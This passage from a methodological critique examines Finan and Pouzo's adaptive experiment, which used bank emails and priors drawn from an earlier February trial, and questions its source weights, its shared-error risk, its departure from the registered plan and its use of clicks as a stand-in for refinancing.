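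The same error affects how Finan and Pouzo interpret the weights. In the interest-rate arm, the north-west had the highest weight for the city, 0.174, mainly because it had the most recipients. They describe it as the region most externally valid for the city because of that weight, but its February rate of 6.4 percent was further from the city's 5.2 percent than the rate in the rest of Buenos Aires, 5.6 percent.

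### Sources that could all be wrong together

The regional sources came from the same bank as the target, used the same two messages and were four months old. This made them likely to transfer from one region to another, so the experiment was an easy test in that respect.

The bank emails were a harder test of transfer over time. All six sources came from a single trial, run when interest rates were more than twice as high. The emails display the interest rate, so a fall in the rate changes the treatment itself. If clients reacted differently in June, all six would be wrong in the same direction, and reweighting them could not correct the error.

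There are signs that this happened. In June, 4.2 percent of clients in the three regions combined clicked on the interest-rate emails, about three standard errors below the 6.3 percent implied by the February rates in the same regions. The click rate for the monthly-payment emails was about 3.6 percent in both months. The advantage of showing the interest rate may therefore have shrunk from 2.7 percentage points to 0.7, although the June estimate is imprecise because only 197 clients received the monthly-payment message.

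The diffuse source is meant to protect against an error that the other sources share, but it was so diffuse that its weight rounded to zero in every arm. Discounting the February results would have been more effective. If the bank had allowed for a typical shift of 2 percentage points in the click rate, a source with 1,160 recipients would have counted as only about 110 recipients. The 248 new interest-rate emails in the city would then have outweighed it.

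### The registered plan

Finan and Pouzo registered the experiment in May 2024 with a planned sample of 10,000 clients, 5,000 per arm. The three experiments used 1,569 emails, of which 197 showed the monthly payment. An adaptive experiment can legitimately stop before reaching its planned size, but the public registry entry contains no stopping rule, value of ε or list of priors. It also states that the trial "does not extend or rely on any prior RCTs", although all the informative priors came from the February trial.

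The full sample would have helped to check the recommendation. With 5,000 clients per arm, the difference in click rates would have had a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, small enough to distinguish an advantage of 2.7 points from one of 0.7. According to the entry, the bank was already using the interest-rate email, so the algorithm's advice was to keep the current message. If that advice was wrong, the bank missed an improvement, which is less harmful than switching to a worse email.

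The registration listed refinancing only as a possible additional outcome. The algorithm used clicks because they arrive within a day or two, while refinancing data take one to two weeks. In his discussion of the 2022 version, Kitagawa asked whether such early substitutes are useful when the outcome that matters takes longer. Finan and Pouzo describe the relationship between clicks and refinancing as clear and stable. In February, however, the interest-rate message detectably increased refinancing only in western Buenos Aires and the north-east. In the city, the estimated effect was 0.05 points, with a standard error of 0.5, so the choice in the June experiment may have been between two emails that led to the same number of refinanced loans.

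Nobody can tell from the June data whether the recommendations were mistakes, because the true click rates are unknown. The 1 percent limit is not enough to decide this, because it depends on assumptions the bank could not check. To find out, the bank would have to keep sending the rejected message to a random share of later clients and compare refinancing as well as clicks.

No later field application or independent replication seems to exist. The 2026 paper by Finan and Pouzo omits the charity and bank applications and tests the method only on simulated data.
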